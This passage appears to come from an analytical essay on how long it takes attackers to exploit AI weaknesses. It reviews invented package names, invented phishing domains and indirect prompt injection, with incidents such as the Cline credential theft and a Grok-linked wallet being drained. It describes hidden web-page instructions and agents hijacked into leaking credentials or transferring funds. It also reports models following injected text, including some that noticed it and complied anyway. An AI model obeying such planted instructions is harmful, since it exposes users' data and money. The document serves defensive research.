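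Some attackers soon appeared. Sonatype's *PyPI and npm Flooded With Over 5,000 Dependency Confusion Copycats* describes packages aimed at Amazon, Zillow, Lyft and Slack, and some of these packages stole sensitive system files. In the same week, a single user uploaded about 5,000 more packages with a message about the risks of software supply chains. These only contacted a server, and Sonatype had seen no malicious behaviour in them. Because this user accounted for most of the increase in registrations, a forecaster who counted registrations would have greatly overestimated the increase in attacks.

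The outcomes most likely differed because Birsan published a new method, with famous victims and large payments, and the news spread widely. Churilov's leak only added more names to use with a method that had been public for almost three years, and hardly anyone downloaded the leak.

### The argument over disclosure

Security researchers were arguing about whether to publish software flaws long before language models. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, describe one side that favours full and immediate disclosure, even without a patch, and another that favours limited disclosure or none. Their results don't fully support either side. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly. But releasing a patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, presumably because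 attackers could use the patch to find the flaw.

Other studies find clearer harm. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more targets and raised the risk of a first attack, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an older study of 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret, which found that attacks increased by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. Attackers already had working methods for all 18, so that figure can't be applied to a weakness that nobody has yet exploited.

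Invented names take much less work to find than these flaws. Discovering a serious software flaw can take months of skilled effort, and publication gives everyone the result. Churilov needed only a week and a small budget to find invented names, and an attacker who wants only a few could spend far less. The best argument for early disclosure is therefore that secrecy hinders attackers little, while registries can't block names they haven't seen and developers can't watch for a problem they haven't heard of.

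The argument for withholding the names is that hardly any honest reader needs them. Programmers can act on the warning that models invent packages without seeing a list. An attacker gains more from a list, particularly one of names that several companies' models invent. Publication is also hard to undo, as the surviving copy of Churilov's list shows. A registry can block a name for everyone at once, whereas a software patch protects only the people who install it. Private disclosure to registries should therefore achieve most of the protection, provided that the registries have a way to receive the list, which npm in effect did not.

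Churilov settled on a similar position despite finding no effect of publication. The fourth version of the paper prints no further names from the shared list, and its examples use only names that outsiders can't register. Rates and categories remain public, and verified researchers can ask for the models' raw answers.

Withholding data makes mistakes harder for outsiders to catch. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 127 invented names common to all five models. The corrected number is 104, and Churilov could not reproduce the 127 even from the stored data. Those versions also said that the raw answers were in a restricted archive, but Churilov had never deposited them. Controlled access is a reasonable compromise only if other researchers can get the data.

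Churilov's result is fairly strong evidence that publishing a little-read list doesn't set off a large wave of registrations, though a famous list might. The experiment also can't show whether articles about slopsquatting, which had been circulating since 2023, inspired people to become attackers. Those people could have targeted published and unpublished names alike, which would raise both registration rates together and leave no difference to measure.

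This matters for forecasting because a warning will later look like an accurate prediction if it inspires an attack, and like a false alarm if it leads a registry to block the dangerous names.

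## Invented web addresses

Models also invent web addresses. Each address contains a *domain*, such as example.com, and anyone can register an unowned domain for a few dollars. Someone who asks a chatbot where to log in to a bank may get a plausible domain that nobody owns. The link won't work unless someone registers the domain, but an attacker can register it and put up a copy of the bank's login page to steal passwords, which is a form of *phishing*.

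The security company Netcraft warned about invented web addresses on 1 July 2025, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025). Netcraft asked a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using ordinary questions such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand and five to unrelated businesses. The other 28 were unregistered, inactive or *parked* (owned but not in use). Rashid warned that attackers could easily claim many of the unregistered ones. The model made more errors for small banks and credit unions than for global companies, probably because its training data contained less about the smaller institutions.

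The 34% is a share of distinct domains, not of answers, so it doesn't support Rashid's further conclusion that a chatbot could send more than one in three users to the wrong site. If a model gave a bank's real domain 98 times and two wrong ones once each, two thirds of its domains would be wrong but only 2% of its answers. In Rashid's one real phishing case, the AI search engine Perplexity recommended an existing fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo, so its error was choosing a bad source, not inventing an address.

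In September, Li and Gao (2025) published a larger academic study, *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, in which they gave four models more than 400,000 prompts based on programmers' questions. Depending on the model, between 1.67% and 3.35% of the domains in the answers were open to takeover, a far lower rate than for package names in the same study. Some of these domains had once been real, including an expired one that had belonged to a software project whose package still got 433 downloads a week. An attacker who bought that domain might also get visitors who had never used a model.

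### A watch list of unowned domains

In *Phantom Squatting*, published on 30 June 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to predict which domains attackers would register. "Phantom squatting" is the team's term for registering domains that models invent, by analogy with slopsquatting. The team generated 685,339 questions about 913 brands and put each to two small, cheap models, released in April and June 2025, at three levels of randomness. The models produced 2.1 million different addresses, of which 809,455 led nowhere. Unit 42 reduced these to about 250,000 unregistered domains and monitored new registrations for matches.

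The questions were designed to make the models invent things. Many asked for pages that may never have existed, such as an administrators' dashboard for a particular online shop, and relied on the models' tendency to accept a false premise. The 37% share of dead addresses therefore isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users get one. A further 13,229 addresses (0.61%) already led to malicious content. Unit 42 also calls these hallucinations, but the addresses existed, so the models may have learned some of them from training data.

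The size of the watch list is uncertain. Unit 42 also reports that only about 87,630 of the dead addresses had an unregistered domain, and that the rest were invented pages or subdomains on existing domains. Each address contains only one registrable domain, so 87,630 addresses can't yield 250,000 unregistered domains. Unit 42 doesn't explain the difference. The list averages about 270 domains per brand if the larger figure is right, and at most 96 if the smaller one is.

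Unit 42 defines the *adversarial exploitation window* as the time from when a model first produces a domain until an attacker registers it. A negative window means the attacker registered the domain first. The study gives windows for six cases.

| Window | Organization imitated | What the attacker did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 days | A national postal service | Offered a malicious Android app |
| 45 days | A sports betting company | Copied the site to steal logins, mainly in Bangladesh |
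| 40 days | A competing betting company | Same attacker and same method |
| 35 days | A regional European bank | Re-registered a domain; Unit 42 gives no further details |
| 23 days | A postal service's online marketplace | Built a fake shop to collect payment and identity details |
| −11 months | A large bank in the United Arab Emirates | Tried to steal database administrators' logins |

According to Unit 42's summary, the team predicted the use of these domains 18 to 51 days ahead, but the positive windows stated for individual cases range from 23 to 51 days. The only 18 in the case descriptions is the number of minutes one attacker took to register both betting domains. The 18-day figure may come from a seventh domain, which Unit 42 lists without stating its window.

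The attacker registered the betting domains within minutes of each other, yet their windows differ by five days, almost entirely because Unit 42's models first produced the names at different times. Both models had been available since mid-2025, and if Unit 42 had asked its questions three months earlier, the windows would probably have been about three months longer. The window therefore measures how much notice Unit 42 had rather than how quickly attackers respond to a model's mistake.

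### Did attackers get the names from models?

The six cases show only that attackers and models produced the same names. Unit 42 nevertheless concludes that attackers are registering invented domains to intercept traffic from AI systems. A day later, OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, repeated this as fact. Singh's *How AI Hallucinations Create New Security Risks for Users* tells Palo Alto Networks' customers that attackers "systematically probe AI models" to find such domains.

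The best evidence that an attacker consulted a model comes from the 23-day case. Unit 42 recovered the attacker's files and found that an AI coding assistant had helped to build the fake shop. Session logs show that the attacker used it to copy real shop pages, write the server code and set up a channel for stolen data. Unit 42 infers that the domain also came from a model's prediction, but it doesn't report any request for a domain name in those logs, and it would surely have mentioned one. Many people who write software use such assistants, so the attacker's use of one is weak evidence of where the name came from.

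Even an attacker who asked a model for a domain name might only have been brainstorming for a convincing one, which they could have done with any list of common words. Conversion requires the attacker to expect models to send victims to the domain, and Unit 42 doesn't identify any victims who arrived that way.

The second explanation is that attackers and models independently chose the same obvious names. Phishers were combining brand names with ordinary words long before chatbots. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2017) calls this *combosquatting*. It reports 2.7 million such domains, not all of them malicious, for 268 popular trademarks in almost six years of internet records ending in 2016. About 40% added a single element to the trademark, and the added words tended to suit the company's business. Several of Unit 42's domains likewise have a brand name followed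 by a word such as "login" or "business".

The Emirati bank's domain is the clearest example of an attacker choosing a name independently. The attacker registered it on 1 April 2025, about 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it, so the attacker can't have got the name from those models. An older model could have suggested it, but nothing indicates that one did. Unit 42 says that in such cases models and attackers "independently converged" on the same name. It doesn't explain why this couldn't also have happened in the other five cases.

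Unit 42 argues that the models can't have learned the names from training data because both models were released before the malicious registrations. That is wrong for the Emirati bank's domain, since one of the models came out in June 2025. It is also doubtful for the European bank's domain, which apparently had a previous owner. Attackers may want an old domain for its existing reputation. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* cites a count of roughly 65,000 expired domains re-registered every day in the first half of 2026.

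Finally, a list this long was bound to produce some matches. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) counts 588,102 maliciously registered domains reported for phishing between February and April 2026, which includes the dates of both positive cases with published dates. In a sample of about 689,000 phishing domains, *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that 33.9% had a brand name in the domain or subdomain. If that share still held, about 200,000 of the domains reported in those three months used brand names. Unit 42 could get five matches if one in 40,000 of them was on its list. Many of the 200,000 must have imitated brands outside Unit 42's 913, but if only a tenth imitated brands among the 913, one match in every 4,000 of those domains would be enough.

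Unit 42's list produces matches because it is long and contains the kinds of names that phishers already choose. A list of random letters, however long, would match almost nothing. In all six cases, the attackers therefore most likely chose the names independently. Some of them may have consulted a model, but the matches can be explained without it.

This also leaves the lead time between warning and attack uncertain. If the 23-day case was a deliberate use of hallucination, the first known attack came nine months after Rashid's warning. If any match counts, the first was the Emirati case, three months before the warning. It is safer to conclude that there was still no documented case of attackers exploiting this error when Unit 42 published its study, 12 months after the warning.

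### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Unit 42's study, like Churilov's experiment, needed a comparison list of equally plausible names that models don't produce. Researchers could build one from the words that phishers added to brand names before chatbots existed. They would match the two lists by brand, length and ending, fix both in advance, and count the malicious registrations on each. The model's list should have clearly more if attackers get names from models, and about as many if they simply choose obvious names. The matching would be imperfect, because a name that models never produce may also be less obvious to people.

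An easier test would compare all the domain names the models produced with phishing domains from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, since few attackers could have consulted a chatbot before then. If the models' names matched old phishing domains about as often as new ones, there would be little reason to think attackers now get them from models. The researchers would have to exclude domains that appear in public blocklists, because a model could have memorized those.

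Neither comparison would show whether an attacker expected visitors from chatbots. Kintis and colleagues point out that nobody types a long combosquatting domain by accident, so attackers have to lure people there, for example with spam. If a model invented the domain, the attacker would not need a lure. Server logs would therefore be much better evidence than a matching name if they showed visitors coming from chatbots to a site the attacker had never advertised.

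Strange names would also be informative. If an attacker registered a domain that one model often produced but people were unlikely to think of, the name would probably have come from a model. Unit 42 instead prioritizes names that several models produce. Such names may be rare, since Li and Gao found an average overlap of only 0.70% between the domains their four models invented. They are probably also among the most obvious names, and so the ones a person is most likely to choose without a model's help.

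### Why the successful cases give no hit rate

Calculating a hit rate requires counting the failures as well as the successes, but Unit 42 doesn't report how many of the watched domains were registered, or how many of those turned out to be harmless. The team must have had some procedure for harmless ones, since it describes removing a domain from the list if, for example, the brand registers it for its own protection.

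The table below shows three hypothetical outcomes for a list of 250,000 domains. A total of 2,750 domains would be registered at the 1.1% rate that Churilov measured for invented package names over about six months. The 10% malicious share in the last row comes from Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), which found 8.5 million of nearly 85 million new generic domains from 2025 on blocklists by mid-May 2026.

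| Watched domains registered | Malicious registrations | Share of alerts that were right | Share of the list that became malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.002% |
| 2,750 | 5 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 2,750 | 275 | 10% | 0.11% |

Unit 42 could have published the same five positive windows in all three situations. In the first situation, a security team could investigate every alert, but in the second it would spend nearly all its time on harmless domains. The five known successes are one in 50,000 watched domains, or about one in 17,500 if the list held only 87,630 domains. The true rate could be much higher, because Unit 42 may have published only some of its successes.

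The share of attacks that the list missed is also unknown. A list whose alerts are nearly always correct could still miss almost every attack. To estimate the share, Unit 42 would have to count all the phishing domains that imitated the 913 brands during the study and report how many were on the list beforehand.

The windows don't show how long a typical invented domain stays unregistered either. The five positive windows average 39 days, but that average leaves out the censored cases, which could be most of the list. The earliest invention Unit 42 dates is from 18 February 2026, only 132 days before publication.

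Both companies have a commercial interest in the problem. Palo Alto Networks sells filters that block suspicious domains, and Singh's post promotes one that uses the same prediction method. Netcraft sells services for detecting and removing phishing sites. This doesn't make their counts wrong, but buyers have good reason to ask about failed predictions as well as successful ones before choosing a product. Outsiders can't easily check the results themselves, because Unit 42 partly redacted the domains it published and offers the full list only on request.

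### What defenders could do with several weeks' notice

The watch list could be useful even if no attacker has ever consulted a model. If models and phishers tend to choose the same names, a model is an easy way to guess what phishers will register. A buyer would then want to know whether the watch list works better than a simpler list that combines each brand with common words, which Unit 42 didn't test.

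Public blocklists can be slow. Kintis and colleagues found that 20% of abusive combosquatting domains reached a public blocklist almost 100 days after they first appeared in internet records. Unit 42 detected the registration on the same day in the 23-day case and within hours in the 51-day case. A company could block a watched domain as soon as somebody registers it, then unblock it if the owner proves legitimate. The block would need to be fast because the attacker in the 23-day case had prepared the fake shop before registering the domain.

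This kind of alert works only if the name is already on the list, but it matters little whether the name was added two days or seven weeks earlier. The extra weeks help with slower measures, such as a brand registering its most obvious names, asking registrars to watch for others, or reporting the error to the model's developer. A large bank could afford even 270 domains at a few dollars each, though it would have to keep renewing them. Registering every variation is impractical, as Rashid argues, because models will always invent more, but a bank could still protect the names that several models repeat.

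The 23 days' notice was also not specific to this domain. On 8 March, Unit 42 knew only that the domain was one of many thousands that somebody might register, so a defender acting in advance would have had to choose which ones to protect.

Chatbot developers could protect users by checking each address before displaying it, which doesn't require predicting attacks. Li and Gao propose a tool between the model and the programmer that warns about failed web requests and other problems. But checking only whether a domain exists would flag an invented domain while it is harmless and approve it once an attacker has put a phishing page there. For login pages, the check would also have to establish who owns the domain, or at least warn the user if the domain is only a few days old.

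## Instructions hidden in text that models read

To exploit an invented name, an attacker has to register it and wait for a model to repeat it. Models also sometimes follow instructions in material that the user only wanted them to read, which gives attackers more direct control.

When a user asks a model to summarize a web page, the model receives the request and the page as one sequence of *tokens*, the short pieces into which models divide text. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, contrast this with traditional computing, which strictly separates programs from data. A model has no such boundary. Wording and context usually show which sentences come from the user and which from the page, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat them differently. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model may respond to a sentence on the page that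 reads like an instruction as if the user had written it.

Text that a chatbot retrieves can provoke unwanted behaviour, such as hostility, even without an attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) mentions early incidents in which this happened by accident.

### A curiosity with a name

Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which a user asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text, but the model followed instructions in the text instead, even when the request warned that the text might contain tricks. Developers were already building products this way, attaching whatever the user typed to a fixed instruction. Willison also links to a recent academic paper on the problem, so others had noticed it independently.

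The name "prompt injection" refers to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the data to the database separately, and Willison hoped that models could eventually work the same way. But one version of GPT-3 already had separate fields for instructions and input, and it was still vulnerable. In April 2023 Willison added that this solution looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. Rijo reported in *Explaining prompt injection* (September 2026) that there was still no fix. Developers have trained newer models to give some instructions priority over others, which helps "to some extent", according to Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026).

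The first people to exploit the weakness did it for fun. On 15 September 2022, three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users quickly got it to make absurd accusations and threats. Willison (2022) linked to an article that called these users pranksters, and the AI Incident Database lists the episode as a hijacking in *Report 2093*. The episode embarrassed the startup, but there was nothing to steal because the bot could only post messages.

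The next day, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that his amusement was turning to "genuine concern". The attack required only plain language, not programming, and people could copy examples that had worked for others. A defence that stopped 99% of attempts would be inadequate, because somebody would eventually find one that got through. Most of the reasons to expect abuse were therefore public within four days.

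If a prank counts as manipulative use, the lead time was three days. But the pranksters wrote to the bot themselves, whereas in indirect prompt injection the person using the model is the victim.

### What researchers predicted in February 2023

Greshake and colleagues introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* and demonstrated the attack in the same paper, in February 2023. They tested two real products, as well as mock applications they had built before similar products were on sale. One of the real products was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser. The researchers hid their instructions in local copies of pages, so the public never encountered them. Bing Chat followed the hidden instructions and often kept following them for the rest of the conversation. In one test, the instructions told it only to learn the user's real name, and it came up with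 its own small talk to do so.

The other product, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, was harder to manipulate. The attack worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs.

The paper predicted six kinds of harm: theft of personal data, fraud, intrusion into computer systems, malware, manipulated answers, and disruption of the service. The malware would include worms in the form of messages that make one email assistant forward them to the next. The paper expected attackers to take an interest because prompt injection needs less skill and money than other attacks on machine learning, and because the danger to computer systems was "a risk that can only be amplified with autonomous systems".

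The paper's list of possible harms has held up well. By mid-2026 people had tried to commit fraud, manipulate answers and cause disruption on the public web, and an intrusion had probably succeeded. However, the paper gave no dates, and its working demonstrations could have led readers to expect attacks soon. The first reported scam came almost three years later. The paper also assumed a hostile attacker, but a large share of the hidden instructions that researchers later found came from site owners who wanted bots to leave their content alone.

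### Three years of demonstrations

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, review 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They divide an attack into seven steps, from getting malicious text into the model, through overriding its safety training and making the attack persist, to the final damage. None of the three cases from 2023 included more than three steps. Seven of the 12 from 2024 included at least four, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026.

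Almost all of these cases were researchers' demonstrations, and MITRE would class most as Demonstrated and very few as Realized, so the review mainly shows how research progressed. The selection also favours cases that attracted attention. More elaborate demonstrations may mean that attacks became easier, or that researchers needed something more impressive to get noticed.

The change in targets is more useful for forecasting. The first entries concern chatbots that could read web pages and answer questions. In March 2024 researchers demonstrated a worm that spread between email assistants, and in October 2024 a web page caused an agent that was operating a computer to run malicious software on it. The review classes seven of the 21 latest cases, and none of the earlier ones, as attacks on coding assistants, which can often run commands and access passwords.

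In November 2024, a player in a public game persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Players paid for each attempt to talk the agent out of its prize money, so the win was not a crime. It was also not an indirect injection, because the winner wrote to the agent directly. Brodt and colleagues count this as the first real financial impact, and it shows that a model with control over money could lose it.

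### What people hide in web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count of real cases. The researchers searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also included pages from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They checked the 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. About half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

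Affected pages were rare, at about one in 124,000 in Common Crawl. The instances are also repetitive, since 54 templates account for 95% of them. A single template appeared, with nearly the same text, on 1,018 of the 2,042 affected hosts (roughly, websites).

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by apparent purpose. One instance can have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than the total.

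| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, business or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

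The study classes disruption as offensive, which makes the web look more hostile than it probably is. The sites' own operators placed about 80% of all instances. An operator who makes a visiting bot produce nonsense may want to spoil the data of a company that is copying the site, much as other operators ask bots not to use their content. The more dangerous instructions, 157 attempts to make a system run destructive commands and 13 attempts to steal data, made up about 1% of the total.

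About 87% of the instances were invisible to a human visitor. Many were in parts of a page that browsers never display, and others were in text too small or too pale to read. Most people who hid instructions had no obvious criminal purpose, so concealment is weak evidence of malice.

The researchers then tested whether the instructions worked. They presented 100 different example pages in four formats each and asked 13 models to summarize every version, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models obeyed the hidden instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the formatting that would show that a sentence was hidden. Closed commercial models complied in 5 of 800 trials.

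Some attacks failed because the page was too long for the model to produce a usable summary, not because the model resisted. This often happened when models received a page's full code. In six trials, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates are for instructions that people have actually put on web pages, and most of those instructions are crude. An attacker who tried many versions and kept the best could succeed much more often. The harm also depends on the task, because a bad summary does little damage, while an agent with access to a bank account could lose money the first time it followed such an instruction.

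### Whether malicious cases are increasing

In April 2026, Google reported on a search of several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and had people check the results. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple them in a year. But Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 2,500 cases to 3,300 or from 25 to 33, and a rise from 25 to 33 could easily happen by chance.

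Most of the hidden instructions Google found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion or attempts to keep bots away. The malicious cases were attempts to steal data or delete files. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that some of the malicious cases included requests for login details. Google saw little use of the more advanced data-theft techniques researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale. Attackers could have copied these techniques for free, so the delay is useful evidence about how slowly published methods spread.

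The finding of low sophistication calls for some caution, because Google and Khodayari's team both searched for familiar phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid. These searches were better at finding people who copy well-known examples than people who write their own. They also didn't cover private emails, shared documents or most social media, where an attacker could target a particular victim.

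Unit 42 drew on its own security monitoring and concluded, more alarmingly, that attackers are "actively" weaponizing the technique. It describes 12 cases, including attempts to obtain payments, delete data and promote a phishing site. Among the purposes it identified, irrelevant output made up 28.6%, data destruction 14.2%, and evasion of AI content moderation 9.5%. Unit 42 gives no total, but these percentages match six, three and two cases out of 21, so the sample may be very small. A security company's monitoring also picks up more malicious pages than a general archive does, which could explain why destructive instructions are so much more common in its data than in Khodayari's count.

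One of the 12 cases is the earliest reported scam to use the technique. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page that sold dubious glasses and contained hidden text meant to make an AI system approve the advertisement. There is no evidence that the attempt succeeded, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has fooled a working ad-review system.

The security company Forcepoint published similar findings in the same week as Google. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found hidden instructions meant to make agents send money, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint took templates shared between websites as a sign of organized tools. But in Khodayari's data, harmless instructions also repeat a few templates, which suggests the simpler explanation that people copy text they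 have seen elsewhere.

Later reports describe more deliberate crime. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for the technique. Tools would be stronger evidence of criminal interest than a few more such websites, because few criminals would spend time building them without expecting a return. Neither finding establishes that the attacks usually work.

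### Did pranksters and job applicants come before criminals?

In the public record, the pranksters of September 2022 came first, and site owners were active by October 2024 at the latest, 14 months before Unit 42 reported the scam advertisement. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of the Common Crawl pages on which they had found injections. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from October 2024, 5,672 (65.8%) already contained an injection. These figures can't show whether the practice was growing, because the researchers started with pages that still had the text in October 2025 and would have missed any page whose owner had removed it.

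Some job applicants hide text in their résumés that tells AI screening systems to recommend them, and some academic authors do the same in papers for AI systems that help with peer review. These practices are harder to date. Unit 42 counts both among the earlier, low-impact cases. It cites a Guardian article from July 2025 for the papers and a research paper from the same year for the résumés, but both practices may be older. Khodayari's team found only 48 instances that promoted a job candidate, but a search of public web pages would miss most of them because applicants usually send résumés straight to employers.

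The order may partly reflect whose instructions are easiest to detect. Pranksters publicize their successes, and site owners leave their instructions where any crawler can find them. Thieves have reason to hide, and a company whose password is stolen may never learn that it leaked through a model. Someone could therefore have committed a crime this way in 2024 without anyone recording it as prompt injection.

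Even if the pranks did come first, they were a poor warning sign. They showed that the attack was easy, which researchers soon confirmed, but more than three years passed before the first reported scam. Some tricks that people play on chatbots also never become useful to criminals.

The applicants and authors are a more promising sign because they had something to gain. They hid instructions because they believed a model would influence a decision about them. Five months after the Guardian's article, the scam advertisement used the same idea on an ad reviewer instead of a recruiter or peer reviewer. By comparison, the people known to have deliberately registered invented package names were researchers and defenders. There was no similar group of self-interested amateurs, and no attack is confirmed. Both cases fit a pattern in which self-interested amateurs exploit an error before attackers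 do, but two cases are far too few to establish it.

A forecaster could also have drawn on the history of search engines. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that website owners were hiding white text on white backgrounds 25 years ago to improve their search rankings. By August 2026, the same trick had turned up in a US court filing. When software ranks or judges documents, some of their authors will try to influence it with text that humans can't see. In 2023, the search precedent would have supported a confident forecast of manipulation, but it would have been much weaker evidence for a forecast of theft.

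### The first documented losses

The compromise of Cline, an AI coding tool with millions of users, is the strongest candidate for a successful attack with outside victims. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports on their public code repository. Anyone with an account could submit a report, and the agent had broad permissions. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan found that a report containing instructions could start a chain of events that exposed the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

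The researcher reported the flaw to Cline privately on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day, but signs of tampering in its systems go back to 31 January, nine days before publication. That was 30 days after the private report and 41 days after the flaw appeared.

On 17 February, somebody used a stolen credential to release an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking the user. The Hacker News (2026) reports that users downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline replaced it, and that Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), followed two days later. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence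 that user data had been exposed, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Willison (2026) noted that the attacker could have done much worse.

Prompt injection was probably how the attacker got in, but the evidence is indirect. The researcher calls the bug-reporting agent "the most obvious path" and could not tell whether a criminal or another researcher did the tampering. The AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection.

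The dates also complicate the argument over disclosure, because publishing the flaw can't have caused tampering that began nine days earlier. Publication did get the agent removed within a day, after private messages had achieved nothing in 39 days. The release was still possible eight days after publication only because Cline had deleted the wrong credential and left the stolen one working. On the other hand, research by Aikido had already made the general weakness public, and the tampering left traces typical of a free tool that adnanthekhan had published. Attackers could already get the method and the software, so keeping this one flaw secret gave Cline little protection.

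Cline's users got unwanted software, but nobody is known to have lost money. The first documented financial loss outside a game came in May 2026 and involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankr, a service that lets AI agents hold and move cryptocurrency. An attacker used a message on X to make the two systems transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 out of Grok's wallet, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr got about 80% of the money back, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, perhaps because the attacker or an associate had second thoughts. The rest was still in dispute.

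The lead time for indirect prompt injection therefore depends on what counts as the first malicious or manipulative use. All the figures below are counted from the February 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues.

| Event | First documented | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors try to influence AI peer reviewers | July 2025 | 29 months |
| A scammer tries to influence an AI ad reviewer | December 2025 | 34 months |
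| An attacker releases unauthorized software through Cline | February 2026 | 36 months |
| An attacker takes money from Grok's wallet | May 2026 | 39 months |

Conversion includes manipulation, so it had occurred by July 2025. Promotional text on websites may well have appeared earlier, but Khodayari's archive figures don't separate it from other kinds. The later dates matter more for a bank or a software company.

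### Did the wait end because agents could act?

Google explains the delay by saying that attackers used to consider indirect prompt injection exotic and difficult, and that a hijacked system often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. Newer systems can do more, so they are worth more to an attacker. Forcepoint likewise considers an AI low-risk if it can only summarize, and a valuable target if it can send emails, run commands or make payments.

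The losses fit this explanation well. Cline's agent had permissions that led to publishing credentials, and Grok had a wallet. The speed of the Cline attack fits too. Attackers took three years to exploit the general weakness, but only about six weeks to exploit a popular tool that combined it with broad permissions and accepted text from anyone. This suggests that attackers had mainly lacked worthwhile targets, not knowledge of the method.

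The explanation works less well for manipulation. An attacker can benefit from manipulating a peer reviewer's assistant or an ad-review system if somebody relies on its opinion, even if it can't browse, pay or run anything. Authors and scammers were trying to exploit such systems before the first known theft, so the important change for them was probably that organizations had begun to let models help make decisions.

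Agents' abilities can't account for the whole delay either. Researchers had used a web page to take control of a computer through an agent in October 2024, 15 months before the tampering at Cline. Relatively few people may have been using such agents during that time, and those who did may have approved each action themselves. Attackers would also have had less reason to try the attack because its results were unreliable and ordinary phishing and malware still worked.

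Closer attention may have made the change look more sudden than it was. Google, Forcepoint, Unit 42 and Khodayari's team all published their field measurements in March and April 2026. When several groups start looking for something at about the same time, their first reports will cluster even if it has been growing slowly. This could explain the cluster of reports of suspicious web pages, but it is less convincing for the losses, because users would probably also have noticed an unauthorized release of a popular tool or an emptied public wallet in 2024.

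The combination of broad permissions and open access to strangers was visible at Cline before the attack, from the day the maintainers added the agent, and adnanthekhan spotted it within days. To find out how well this combination predicts attacks, researchers would have to list the public projects that had a similar agent at the end of 2025 and count those that attackers later compromised.

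## Marketing that steers chatbot answers

People can influence a chatbot's answer without giving it any instructions. A chatbot that searches the web sometimes bases a confident answer on one or two unreliable pages, so someone may only need to put a false claim on a page the chatbot will find to change its answer.

The error appeared without any attacker when one of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above many of its search results, told people to add glue to pizza sauce. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, trace the advice to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang says that models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website almost the same.

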